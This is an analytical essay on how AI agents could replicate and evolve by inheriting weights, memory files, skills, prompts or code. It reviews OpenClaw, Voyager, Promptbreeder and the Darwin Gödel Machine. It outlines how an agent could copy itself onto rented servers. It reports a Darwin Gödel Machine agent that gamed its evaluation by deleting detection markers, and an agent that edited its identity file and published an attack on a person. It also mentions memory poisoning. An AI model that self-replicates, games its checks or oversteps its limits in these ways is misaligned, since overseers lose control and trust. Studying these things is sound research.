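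A rogue agent would seldom have a reason to reproduce this way. The training script needs to run the parent to match its probabilities, and an agent with that kind of access could usually copy the weight file instead, which is about 1.2 GB for a model of this size. Teaching would make more sense for an agent that can query its model but not read the weights, though it would normally see only the finished text, which carries less information than the probabilities.

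Qwen3-0.6B was also too weak to write the genome it carried. Hintze described the box to other models and asked them to write a genome. Five of nine leading models wrote one that worked, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights. The smallest model to succeed had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B.

### Whether exact copiers stop evolving

Hintze concludes that evolution in self-replicating models may limit itself, because selection favours faithful copying. His results from populations that use weights as the genome support this for blind changes to the weights of very small models. It is less clear that the same would happen to an agent like the one that runs the shop.

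In Hintze's experiment, the weights have to produce a working copying program character by character, so changing a single weight can leave a model unable to copy itself. The shop agent would use an ordinary copying program on its server, which no change to its weights can damage. Such changes might make the agent worse at using the program, but the decline would probably be gradual.

Larger models may also tolerate random changes better. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random numbers to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The larger the model, the more often the change improved its score on a given task, though it usually lowered the score on others. It isn't certain that the altered weights contained new skills. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, matched or beat the improvements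 on most reasoning tasks without changing the model's weights. They added a random bias to its output scores, selected among the resulting variants and combined their answers by voting. Even so, both results are a reason not to assume that random changes would ruin a large model as they ruined Hintze's.

More importantly, a lineage can vary without any change to its weights, because agents with frozen weights can write different memory files. The shop agents with the note about customers left more copies than the rest, and all the shop agents could have had the same weights. Copying the weights exactly even helps, because a note is more likely to have the same effect on a descendant that runs the same model.

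Fine-tuning can introduce variation into the weights themselves. Training moves the weights in a direction that improves results on the training examples, so this variation isn't blind. In an experiment by the AI security company Irregular, an agent fine-tuned the model that its successors would use. Hintze suggests copying the weights and then fine-tuning the copy on a text that the lineage inherits and varies. He calls this "Lamarckian self-modification" and does not count it as Darwinian evolution. But Lewontin's conditions don't depend on where differences come from, so selection could still act on fine-tuned agents.

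Selection could still favour agents that change themselves less. If most edits to a prompt do harm, agents that leave their prompts alone will have more working copies, much like the populations that switched mutation off. The strength of this pressure depends on how much an agent loses from a bad edit. In Hintze's experiments, a lethal mutation always meant the loss of an offspring. An agent could instead test an edited prompt before copying itself, and restore the old version if the new one fails. If a test takes ten minutes and half of all edits fail, finding a usable edit takes 20 minutes on average, and no descendants are lost. But such a test would catch only the failures that appear quickly. An edit that leads a cloud provider to close the agent's account a month later would pass, and by then the copies would have it too.

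## OpenClaw and Voyager: identity files, memories and skills passed on as text

An agent can edit its instructions and notes without any training, and the popular framework OpenClaw depends on this. OpenClaw, which first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, is open-source software for running a personal assistant that keeps working for weeks. The assistant answers messages, runs programs and checks at set times for things to do. The user picks the language model it runs on, often one on a company's servers. Most of the differences between one OpenClaw agent and another are stored in the agent's workspace, a folder of text files.

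### What OpenClaw loads at the start of a session

According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the framework pastes several of these files into the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before any message) on the first turn of a new session. Other files stay on disk until the agent looks for them.

| File | What it holds | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | At the start |
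| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions | At the start |
| IDENTITY.md and USER.md | The agent's name, facts about the user | At the start |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | At the start, shortened if too long |
| Daily notes | Observations and session summaries | Today's and yesterday's when the user starts afresh, older ones only after a search |
| Skills | Procedures, often with a script | A short description at the start, the rest when the agent uses the skill |

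SOUL.md is the identity file. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends filling it with opinions, humour and a level of bluntness, and keeping it short. The guide also includes a ready-made message telling the agent to rewrite its SOUL.md so that it has stronger opinions and gives shorter answers. An agent can make such edits without being asked, unless someone blocks the permission. The default instructions in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* tell the agent: "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity".

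According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, an agent sees a fact in MEMORY.md in every ordinary session, but sees a fact in a three-week-old daily note only if it searches for that fact and finds it.

Skills spread between agents more freely than memories do. *VeriGrey* (2026) describes an OpenClaw skill as a script and a document, SKILL.md, that explains in plain language how to use the script. The agent chooses skills by their descriptions, so it may never use a good script that has a vague description. Anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill to the site ClawHub, where the second most downloaded skill lets agents find and install other skills on their own. A skill can therefore become common through horizontal transmission alone.

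### Copying an agent in 50 kilobytes

An agent of this kind can reproduce without copying a model. The text that distinguishes it from other agents is about 50 KB, and anyone can download the framework for free. The shop agent's 54 GB weight file is about a million times larger. A home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second would take 12 hours to send the weights and 0.04 seconds to send the text.

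Since March 2026, AI safety researchers have discussed such agents as "personality self-replicators". To copy itself, an agent has to get a server, install OpenClaw on it and transfer its own files. Current models can do each of these, and an agent whose owner has given it a cloud account may not need to break into a server. The copies then keep editing their files, as OpenClaw agents normally do, and versions that spread well become more common. If this is right, agents could start replicating through text alone well before they can reliably steal and run the weights of a leading model. The harm would probably resemble that of computer viruses: spam, scams and computing time charged to other people.

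The price is dependence. Every reply has to come from a model that somebody else runs, and every month somebody has to pay for the server. A model provider can block the account, a hosting company can switch off the machine, and a bank can stop the card. Palisade's copies, by contrast, carried a model with them and could have gone on answering after any provider had cut them off. An agent that loses one provider can switch to another, though the new model may read the same files differently. (The 50 KB doesn't include money or passwords.)

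Renting a model lets a copy use a far stronger one than it could fit on a cheap server. But when the provider upgrades that model, the whole lineage changes at once, so the upgrade creates no differences between copies for selection to act on. The agent also usually can't fine-tune a rented model, so text and code are almost the only parts of itself that it can change.

Some critics object to the word "personality" here because an agent's character comes from the weights as well as the prompt, and a model like Claude keeps to a fairly narrow range of characters whatever SOUL.md contains. They argue that the 50 KB reproduces only a small part of the agent. The usual reply is that the copy doesn't need to carry the weights, since it can rent the same model its parent rented. That seems right as long as the model stays available. How small the copied part is depends on how much the files change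 behaviour, and there is some evidence on that.

There is much less evidence that OpenClaw agents have reproduced by themselves. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) mention, but did not investigate, online reports of agents creating second-generation agents that could pass the identity checks on Moltbook, a Reddit-like network for AI agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a list from Northeastern University's Bau Lab, describes an agent named Flux as having begun in a conversation with another agent, Ash, rather than being set up by a human. The agents or their collaborators wrote the introductions in this list, and the lab was running the agents, so Flux is at most an example of supervised reproduction.

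### Voyager's skill library

The idea of an agent that improves by saving text is older than OpenClaw. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an agent that played the video game Minecraft by writing small programs. It used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and never changed its weights. Everything it learned went into a skill library, which grew in four steps:

1. **Writing.** GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's situation, such as crafting a stone shovel, and writes a program to do it.
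2. **Checking.** The program runs in the game. GPT-4 sees the error messages and the game's feedback and revises the program. A second GPT-4 instance judges whether the task is complete. After four failed rounds the agent moves on to another task.
3. **Storing.** GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a description of each successful program. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The library files the program under those numbers.
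4. **Retrieving.** For a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general plan. The library compares the embedding of the plan and the current feedback with the stored ones and returns the five closest programs, which GPT-4 can then reuse inside a longer program.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. Without its skill library, its progress levelled off in the later stages.

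Wang and colleagues then ran something close to an inheritance test. They emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four tasks it hadn't seen, with three attempts of up to 50 rounds at each. They also gave the library to a different agent scaffold, AutoGPT, which they had adapted to Minecraft and also ran on GPT-4.

| Agent | Solved, of 12 attempts | Average rounds, by task |
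|---|---|---|
| Voyager with the library | 12 | 18 to 21 |
| Voyager without it | 11 | 26 to 36 |
| AutoGPT with the library | 4 | 30 to 39 on the three tasks it solved |
| AutoGPT without it | 0 | None solved |

The inherited skill library saved Voyager time more than it added ability. Without the library, Voyager still solved nearly every task but needed about 50% more rounds. That difference could still matter for reproduction if every round costs money. AutoGPT gained an ability it had lacked, which is better evidence that skills can pass between agents with different scaffolds. But both scaffolds used GPT-4, so the test doesn't show how a weaker or differently trained model would use the same programs. The exact numbers are also uncertain because there were only three attempts per task.

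Checking programs before storing them seems to have mattered a great deal. When Wang and colleagues removed the check, the agent discovered 73% fewer items. Some of that drop came from the agent not knowing when to move on to the next task, so the figure doesn't measure only the harm from storing bad skills. The check also sometimes failed to recognise spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider, and mistakes like this could keep a working program out of the library.

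In this experiment, researchers copied the whole library. Voyager's programs often call earlier programs, so an uncontrolled agent that copied only part of the library could pass on a complicated skill without the simpler ones it needs.

### Memories and skills from other agents

By 2026, agents could use notes written by agents in other frameworks. OpenClaw can import memories from the programming assistants Codex and Claude Code, and from Hermes, a rival agent made by Nous Research. It stores them in a separate searchable folder instead of adding them to MEMORY.md. An OpenClaw agent therefore has to search for an imported fact, even if the original agent read it at the start of every session.

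Nous Research's *Openclaw Migration*, which moves agents in the other direction, copies SOUL.md unchanged, converts MEMORY.md into Hermes's own memory entries, and exports a list of entries that don't fit. It copies skills into a separate folder, and if two skills have the same name, the user chooses which to keep. The persona can therefore arrive intact while some memories drop out of use. An agent copying its folder to another OpenClaw installation would need no conversion, but a lineage that moved between frameworks would lose something at each move.

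Anthropic's trials, in which one instance of a small model passed notes to the next, are closer to real inheritance because each instance faced the same kind of job as the one before. However, the experimenters arranged the handover. Outside an experiment, a parent agent would have to decide what to write down, and it could be wrong.

Attackers can also add wrong entries. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Srivastava and He showed that false experiences planted in an agent's stored memory can influence the agent when it later retrieves them. In a lineage, one such entry could reach every descendant that copies the folder. OpenClaw now tries to limit this by recording where memory came from, keeping files marked as untrusted out of the automatic context, and not promoting material from untrusted sources into MEMORY.md. These filters protect a lineage only if its members leave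 them switched on, and they can't catch an agent's own mistakes.

### How an exact copy loses information

Even a descendant with a perfect copy of the folder may act as if part of it were missing.

OpenClaw stores part of the agent outside the workspace folder. It keeps conversation histories in a database elsewhere on the machine and can load skills from shared folders. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic analysis of the software, found that the choice of model is in a separate configuration file. If a parent copies only its workspace, the new installation may therefore run a different model with fewer skills and no past conversations. Copying the whole installation avoids most of this but makes the transfer larger.

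The framework may also load only part of a file. By default, OpenClaw cuts each file at 12,000 characters and the total at 60,000. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which describes agents on another version, gives a limit of 20,000 per file. If the shop agent's MEMORY.md has grown to 15,000 characters, the model reads all of it under the higher limit but misses at least 3,000 characters under the lower one. A parent and its copy could therefore read different amounts of the same file just because the copy installed a newer release.

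Some sessions load fewer files than others. Under the default AGENTS.md, only the agent's main session loads MEMORY.md. In an earlier release, helpers that an agent started for a subtask received AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md but not SOUL.md or any memories, according to *system prompt*, a mirror of OpenClaw's documentation. An agent that treated such a helper as its offspring would pass on its rules but not its persona. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that in Hermes, the model works from its memory as it stood when the session began, so a note saved during a session has no effect until the next one.

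OpenClaw agents find older notes by searching. The search matches by both meaning and keyword, which helps when the agent words its query differently from the note. But the agent has to decide to search, and its instructions let it answer directly if what it has already read seems sufficient. A descendant that doesn't know a note exists has little reason to look for it. OpenClaw also recalls some project notes automatically, but it allows one second for this, and if the storage is slow the agent continues without them.

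Long conversations also lose detail because OpenClaw replaces the older part of a session with a summary when the session nears the limit of what the model can read at once. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the summarising model receives at most 160,000 characters, or about 40,000 tokens. If the older history runs to 150,000 tokens, more than 70% of it is left out. Half of the allowance goes to the newest messages in that older history, a quarter to the user's older messages, a tenth to the very oldest messages, and the rest to samples from in between. If the summary fails its quality checks, OpenClaw stores the best one it has, a fallback its developers call "deliberately lossy".

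Before OpenClaw compacts a conversation, it prompts the agent to save important facts in its daily note. The full conversation stays on disk, but a workspace-only copy may receive only what the agent saved. Summarising destroys old variation, but it can also create new variation, because two copies with identical histories could happen to save different facts and their descendants would inherit the difference.

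Finally, the agent rewrites its memory. OpenClaw runs a regular background process called dreaming, which scores short-term notes, promotes some to MEMORY.md and merges or replaces entries there. It promotes only notes that have come up often and in response to different queries. This is a kind of selection, but it acts on notes within one agent and favors notes that are looked up often. A note on how to recover after a provider closes the account might come up once a year and never be promoted, even if the lineage's survival depended on it.

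### What the files change in behaviour

Wilson and colleagues provide the most direct measurements. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each, and changed one part at a time. Four agents received different SOUL.md files: a terse Oracle, a friendly Mirror, an argumentative Contrarian and a talkative Explainer. These four ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, as did the control agent, which had the default files. Four others kept the default files but ran on different models.

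| Agent | Words per post or comment | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities it posted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 92 | 11 | 8 |
| Oracle | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Mirror | 84 | 8 | 4 |
| Contrarian | 122 | 33 | 7 |
| Explainer | 261 | 11 | 9 |
| Default files, GPT 5.4 | 96 | 15 | 1 |
| Default files, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 144 | 14 | 6 |
| Default files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 191 | 20 | 1 |
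| Default files, Claude Opus 4.7 | 216 | 16 | 5 |

Changing SOUL.md alone moved the average length from 9 words to 261. That is a large effect for a page of text, and it suggests that the files are more than a thin layer, at least for style. The effect is less surprising because the researchers wrote the personalities to be as different as possible and told Oracle to speak rarely. An agent's own edits would mostly be smaller.

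With the same files, Opus wrote more than twice as much as GPT 5.4 and posted in five communities, while GPT 5.4 posted in one. So the same inherited text can produce a noticeably different agent on a different model. The comparison with the control is less reliable, because the control's scheduled message included an instruction to follow its SOUL.md personality, while the message for the other four only included an instruction to engage with the platform. Wilson and colleagues also didn't try the four personalities on other models, so we don't know whether Contrarian would still argue on Qwen.

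The memory results are harder to interpret. Four more agents either kept full memory or had their files wiped before each session, and were either given free rein or told to check every action first. Among those with free rein, the agent with memory posted in eight communities and the one without posted in five. Among the cautious agents, the one with memory posted in four and the one without posted in 11. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory doesn't settle into habitual communities, but that would predict the opposite result for the agents with free rein. With only one agent per condition, chance is a plausible explanation. OpenClaw also kept one continuing session per agent, so those with wiped files may still have had access to earlier messages.

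None of these agents could edit its SOUL.md. Wilson and colleagues removed the permission because an earlier agent had published an attack on the programmer Scott Shambaugh, who described the case. They cite it as an example of how an agent's personality can drift once it edits its own identity file. One case is little evidence of how often drift happens or in which direction, but it suggests that self-edits can change more than the length of a post.

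Rules may also stay in use after the model they suited has been replaced. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, Anthropic recalls giving Claude Code strict instructions to prevent disasters such as deleted files, even though the guidance wasn't always right. It recommends leaving more to the judgement of newer models. A lineage could go on copying an old rule after switching to a model that works better without it, and no error message would reveal the problem.

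### One note over three generations

Suppose the shop agent writes in its daily note that looking for new customers works better than cutting costs. For the note to affect a descendant's decision, it has to be in the descendant's files, and the descendant has to find it before deciding and then act on it. Assume that the chances of these three steps are 95%, 80% and 90%, and that each step is independent of the others. These numbers are invented, since OpenClaw publishes no such rates.

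How a parent passes on its memory makes a large difference to what its offspring inherits. The parent can copy the whole file, including notes it never read, or write a new one based only on what it has read. If it writes a new one, the offspring won't get any note the parent failed to find.

| | Has the note | Also finds it | Also acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole file copied** | | | |
| Child | 95% | 76% | 68% |
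| Grandchild | 90% | 72% | 65% |
| Great-grandchild | 86% | 69% | 62% |
| **Memory rewritten by each parent** | | | |
| Child | 95% | 76% | 68% |
| Grandchild | 72% | 58% | 52% |
| Great-grandchild | 55% | 44% | 40% |

The child's chances are the same in both cases because the first parent wrote the note and knows about it. After that, copying the file loses 5% of the notes per generation, while rewriting loses 24%.

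If the great-grandchild runs on a different model that follows the note only 50% of the time, its chance of acting on the note falls from 62% to 34% with file copying. Changing the model doesn't remove the note, so a later descendant that goes back to the original model would follow it as often as before. A trait can therefore disappear from behaviour for a generation and still be inherited.

Whether the note spreads depends on how many copies its carriers leave. In the earlier example, agents that read the advice left 1.9 copies on average and the others left 1.3. If a fraction *q* of carriers find the note, carriers leave an average of 1.3 + 0.6 × *q* copies. With whole-file copying, 95% of those copies have the note, so it spreads if 0.95 × (1.3 + 0.6 × *q*) exceeds 1.3, which requires a *q* above about 0.11. With rewriting, only the carriers that found the note pass it on, so 0.95 × 1.9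 × *q* has to exceed 1.3, which requires a *q* above about 0.72.

A note that most descendants overlook can therefore still spread if they copy it along with everything else. Bad advice can also persist because few agents read it. Suppose reading a note cut an agent's average number of copies from 1.3 to 1.0, but only one in ten agents carrying the note ever found it. Carriers would still average 1.27 copies, so selection would take a long time to remove the note.

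## Promptbreeder, ADAS and the Darwin Gödel Machine: inherited prompts and code

The shop agent's note about customers is a single change. To study whether many such changes can build on one another, several research groups have bred prompts or agent programs over many generations, using test scores to decide which versions leave descendants. In Promptbreeder, a child inherits prompts and an instruction for rewriting them. In ADAS, it can inherit the design of a whole agent program, but a separate model writes all the programs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents edit their own code, so a child also inherits the tools it will use to make the next edit. None of the three systems changes the model's weights.

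### Promptbreeder: prompts and the instructions that change them

In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) kept a population of 50 units, each with two task prompts and a mutation prompt. Google's PaLM 2-L used one task prompt to produce the working for a question and the other to produce the final answer. The same model rewrote the task prompts by following the instruction in the mutation prompt.

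In each generation, Promptbreeder pairs the units at random and scores them on 100 questions from a training set. The better unit in each pair survives, and a mutated copy of it overwrites the other. A run usually lasted 20 to 30 generations.

Suppose the surviving unit has the task prompt "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". Its mutation prompt begins "Say that instruction again in another way" and includes an instruction not to reuse any of the original words. The software joins the two prompts and sends them to the model. A made-up example of a reply is "Work out each sum described here and write its result in digits." The reply becomes the child's task prompt, and the child keeps its parent's mutation prompt. In symbols, the new task prompt is *P′* = LLM(*M* + *P*), where *M* is the mutation prompt, *P* is the parent's task prompt and + joins the texts.

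The mutation prompt, *M*, can change too. The software puts it after a fixed instruction, *H*, to summarise and improve the text that follows, and the model returns a new mutation prompt, *M′* = LLM(*H* + *M*). The model then immediately uses *M′* to rewrite the unit's task prompt. A mutation prompt does not itself affect how well its unit answers questions, so it spreads only if the task prompts it produces score well, much as accurate copying spread indirectly in Hintze's population.

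Promptbreeder picks each mutation at random from nine types. In one type, which is Lamarckian, the model sees a correct worked answer and guesses the instruction that led to it, and the guess becomes the new task prompt. Prompts can also spread horizontally, because after any mutation there is a 10% chance that a task prompt from another unit replaces the new one.

On eight sets of maths and common-sense questions, the evolved prompts beat Plan-and-Solve, a strong hand-written method, by 2 to 23 percentage points on the same model. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, the evolved prompts scored 83.9% and Plan-and-Solve scored 60.5%. In recognising hate speech, evolved prompts reached 89%, compared with 80% for a simple hand-written prompt.

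Promptbreeder's best GSM8K prompt without worked examples was "SOLUTION", and one of its evolved prompts for translating English into German was a line of assembly code. The translation prompts came with worked examples, which probably showed the model what to do. Prompts this odd may have scored well because of quirks in PaLM 2-L, in which case a descendant running on another model would gain little by inheriting them.

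Fernando and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using smaller populations of ten, and nearly every removal lowered performance. Starting from varied task prompts helped most across the datasets, while starting from varied mutation prompts made results worse on GSM8K. In another test, they gave the system only the vague description "Solve the Problem" for the hate-speech task. The full version scored 81.6%, and the version without the Lamarckian mutation scored 64.6%. A version with only that mutation scored 68.7%, which rose to 70.4% when the mutation prompts could also change. In this test, learning from successful answers mattered much more than inheriting better instructions for mutation.

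### ADAS: whole programs from a fixed writer

In 2024, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune proposed Automated Design of Agentic Systems, or ADAS. Their method evolves agents, which are programs that control how often to call a model, which prompts to use and how to combine the answers. The population is an archive that starts with a few hand-designed agents. GPT-4 reads the archive, describes a new design and writes the code for it. If the code crashes, GPT-4 can try several times to fix it. The software then tests the new agent on sample problems and adds it to the archive with its score.

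GPT-4 receives the earlier designs together, so a new program can borrow from several of them and need not have one clear parent. The best programs beat hand-designed agents by 13.6 points out of 100 on a reading test and 14.4 percentage points on a maths test. GPT-4 writes every new program, rather than the agents in the archive, so an agent's skill at programming would not benefit its descendants.

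*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that edit their own code with an ADAS-style version in which the original agent makes every edit. Scores on a programming test rose from 20% to 39% when the original agent made the edits, and to 50% when agents edited themselves. Roughly two thirds of the self-editing agents' gain therefore didn't require them to inherit a better editor.

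### One generation of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Since such proofs are impractical for real agents, the Darwin version tries the change and measures the result. It starts from one simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each run produced 80 new agents, in four steps:

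1. **Parent choice.** The software draws a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. **Self-edit.** OpenAI's o1 reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the change into its own code to produce a child.
3. **Test.** The child attempts ten programming tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents then attempt another 140.
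4. **Archive.** Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The software discards the others.

The rule for choosing parents gives an agent with score *a* and *n* working children the weight 1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*). This weight is always above zero, so even weak agents can be chosen. A childless agent that solves 50% of tasks has a weight of 0.5 and one that solves 20% has a weight of 0.047, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to be the next parent. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are almost equally likely to be chosen.

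The tasks came from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains real bug reports from Python projects, and an agent has to change the project's code so that it passes hidden tests. Polyglot contains exercises in six programming languages. In the Polyglot run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still edited the agents' code, but the agents used OpenAI's smaller o3-mini to do the exercises. Their scores therefore measured how well the code worked with o3-mini, which is only indirectly related to how well an agent could edit itself.

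### What the descendants inherited and gained

The original agent could only view or overwrite whole files. One edit let it view selected lines and replace specific text. Other edits made the agent attempt a task several times, take earlier attempts into account, and have a model pick the best solution. A human programmer might make improvements like these. Each descendant inherited all the earlier edits in its line as part of its code.

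The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, the score on the 50 tasks used for selection rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. But when Zhang and colleagues tested both agents on the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, while the original's score hardly changed, at 14.2%. Picking the best of many agents on 50 tasks favours agents that were lucky on those tasks, which probably explains much of the best agent's drop.

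| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks | Children that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, edits only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

Without the archive, agents still edited themselves, but the gains almost disappeared. A bad edit in that setup becomes the starting point for every later edit. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent shows why the archive helped. Twice, a child scored lower than its parent, but later descendants outscored both. A system that always edited the top scorer would have abandoned that line.

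The last column roughly measures inherited reproductive ability. In the full system, 41 of 80 children could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 when the original agent made every edit. Better editors seem to have produced more viable children. But self-editing without the archive also produced only 26 such children, so the improvement depended on having good parents to choose from.

### Inherited code under another model

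The SWE-bench agent's evolved code also helped other models. Replacing the original code with the evolved code raised o3-mini's score from 23.0% to 33.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19.0% to 59.5%, a larger gain than for the model used during evolution.

The Polyglot agent's code transferred much less well. It had more than doubled o3-mini's score, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but each gain amounts to only about three of the benchmark's 225 tasks. The evolved code may mostly have corrected weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't have. A lineage that changed models could therefore lose nearly all the benefit of the code it inherited.

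Code that had evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as code that had evolved on all six languages. Improvements also carried over between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, and the agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original.

These transfers between benchmarks matter more now that SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its credibility. Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmark because people had checked that its tasks were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI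 progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

Bad tests lower the scores of parents and children alike, so they cast more doubt on the 50% figure than on the comparison with 20%. Memorisation is a bigger worry, because a better editing tool might only make it easier for a model to write out a solution it has memorised. This is less of a worry for the doubled score on Polyglot, because neither the tasks nor the solutions came from SWE-bench.

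### An agent that gamed its evaluation

In a side experiment, the researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucinations in which an agent claims to have used a tool that it never ran. The evaluation detected false claims using special markers in the agent's logs. One agent removed the markers, despite instructions not to, and received credit for solving the problem when it had only hidden it from the evaluation. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that helped develop the system, described the result in its May 2025 announcement.

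An edit like this can be inherited just like a better editing tool. Under the main experiment's rule, an agent with no children and a faked score of 90% would have a weight of 0.98, about twice that of one with a real score of 50%. (A faked score of 100% would backfire, because the rule excludes agents with nothing left to improve.) Its descendants would inherit the disabled check, making every later score in that line unreliable.

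Zhang and colleagues found no such cheating in the main runs. They looked especially for edits with hard-coded answers, because o1 could read the hidden tests when it proposed improvements. The transfer to other benchmarks is also evidence that the agents had not merely learned the answers.

### Successors in 2026: DarwinX and SIA

Later systems changed how parents are chosen and how much of the process agents can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the results of an agent's whole branch of descendants rather than the agent's own score. This is closer to biological fitness, since an agent with a mediocre score can have excellent offspring. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not edit the software that chose parents and managed the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system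 called Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too.

*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) evolved the prompts, skills, tools and control flow of a Salesforce agent while keeping its model fixed. It accepts a child agent only if the child's total gain over its parent is positive and its total losses stay within a limit. Suppose a parent solves task A in all three attempts and task B in none, while its child solves each task in two of three. The child gains two thirds on B and loses one third on A, so it passes if the limit is at least one third. A child that passes must repeat its success in further tests before it can become a parent.

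The system also tries to combine branches that are good at different tasks, which the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't do. It merges their edits and keeps the result only if it can solve every task that either branch could solve.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the evolved agent scored 83.2% and the original scored 75.5% with the same model. The selection process had used the same tasks. On TerminalWorld, the researchers kept 41 tasks out of training. The evolved agent scored 100% on the tasks it trained on and 68.3% on the new ones. The original scored 61.0% on the new tasks, a difference of three tasks that could easily be chance.

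The strongest result came from WebArena-Infinity, a set of 1,260 tasks in web applications such as email and invoicing. The agent evolved on 300 artificial tasks that another model had graded, and its score on the benchmark's own tasks rose from 43.5% to 93.0%. These figures exclude solutions that broke the rules, for example by reading information meant only for the evaluation. Confirmed violations fell from 293 to 17, though software guards may have contributed. This suggests that selection doesn't always favour cheating.

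It's unclear how much DarwinX's new parts contribute to its results, because Zhang, Dai and colleagues didn't test them separately. On TerminalWorld, a merged agent solved 28 tasks, while the four specialists each solved 24 to 27. In the WebArena-Infinity run, the system rejected every merge it tried, so the large improvement there came from successive edits within a single lineage.

The system in *SIA*, a preprint from the company Hexo Labs, can change a model's weights as well as the agent's scaffold (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026). It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to improve an agent that ran on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. After each round, Claude could either rewrite the agent's scaffold or train an adapter for its model. In all three experiments, Claude began with the scaffold and turned to training when progress stalled.

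| Task | First scaffold | Best after scaffold edits | After training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing a fast program for a GPU (higher is faster) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Hebbar and colleagues conclude that training gives a model knowledge that no scaffold can provide. The GPU result fits that view best, because training brought a twelvefold improvement after scaffold edits had achieved almost nothing. The legal result is weaker evidence, because the training apparently rewarded the model for its results on the test cases. In the gene-activity task, the decisive discovery was two lines of code that round the estimates to non-negative whole numbers. The trained model found those lines, but an agent could now pass them on in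 a text file without any of the new weights.

SIA also has no population, because each new version replaces the last. It is useful here mainly as evidence that one agent can accumulate changes in both its code and its weights.

### Losses that add up

A child agent can be better than its parent on average and still lose an ability. DarwinX was designed to prevent such losses, but of the 88 Terminal-Bench tasks that Zhang, Dai and colleagues could compare, its final agent did better on 36 and worse on nine. Some of those nine declines may be noise, since only six were larger than ten percentage points.

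Small losses are especially hard to stop. A check that ignores drops of less than one point would approve 20 successive edits that each lower the score on the same kind of task by half a point, leaving the last agent ten points worse than the first. Zhang, Dai and colleagues report that HarnessX, another 2026 system, accumulates regressions this way even though it checks every edit. DarwinX therefore retests a child on tasks its lineage has already solved.

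Stricter checks can also block useful changes. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent on SWE-bench descended from two agents that had done worse than their parents. A rule that rejected every decline would have prevented the losses, but it would also have eliminated those two ancestors, and the best agent with them.

### How a model's edits differ from blind mutation

A language model's edits are less likely to be fatal than random ones because the model has learned what working code looks like. In Hintze's first genome, which had no spare text to absorb mistakes, every copying error made the offspring sterile. About half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's children could still edit code, even though their parents had rewritten whole functions rather than single characters. Losing the other half is still a high failure rate for deliberate edits. The comparison is rough because the two experiments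 used different programs and defined failure differently. A fair test would apply random edits and a model's edits to the same agent.

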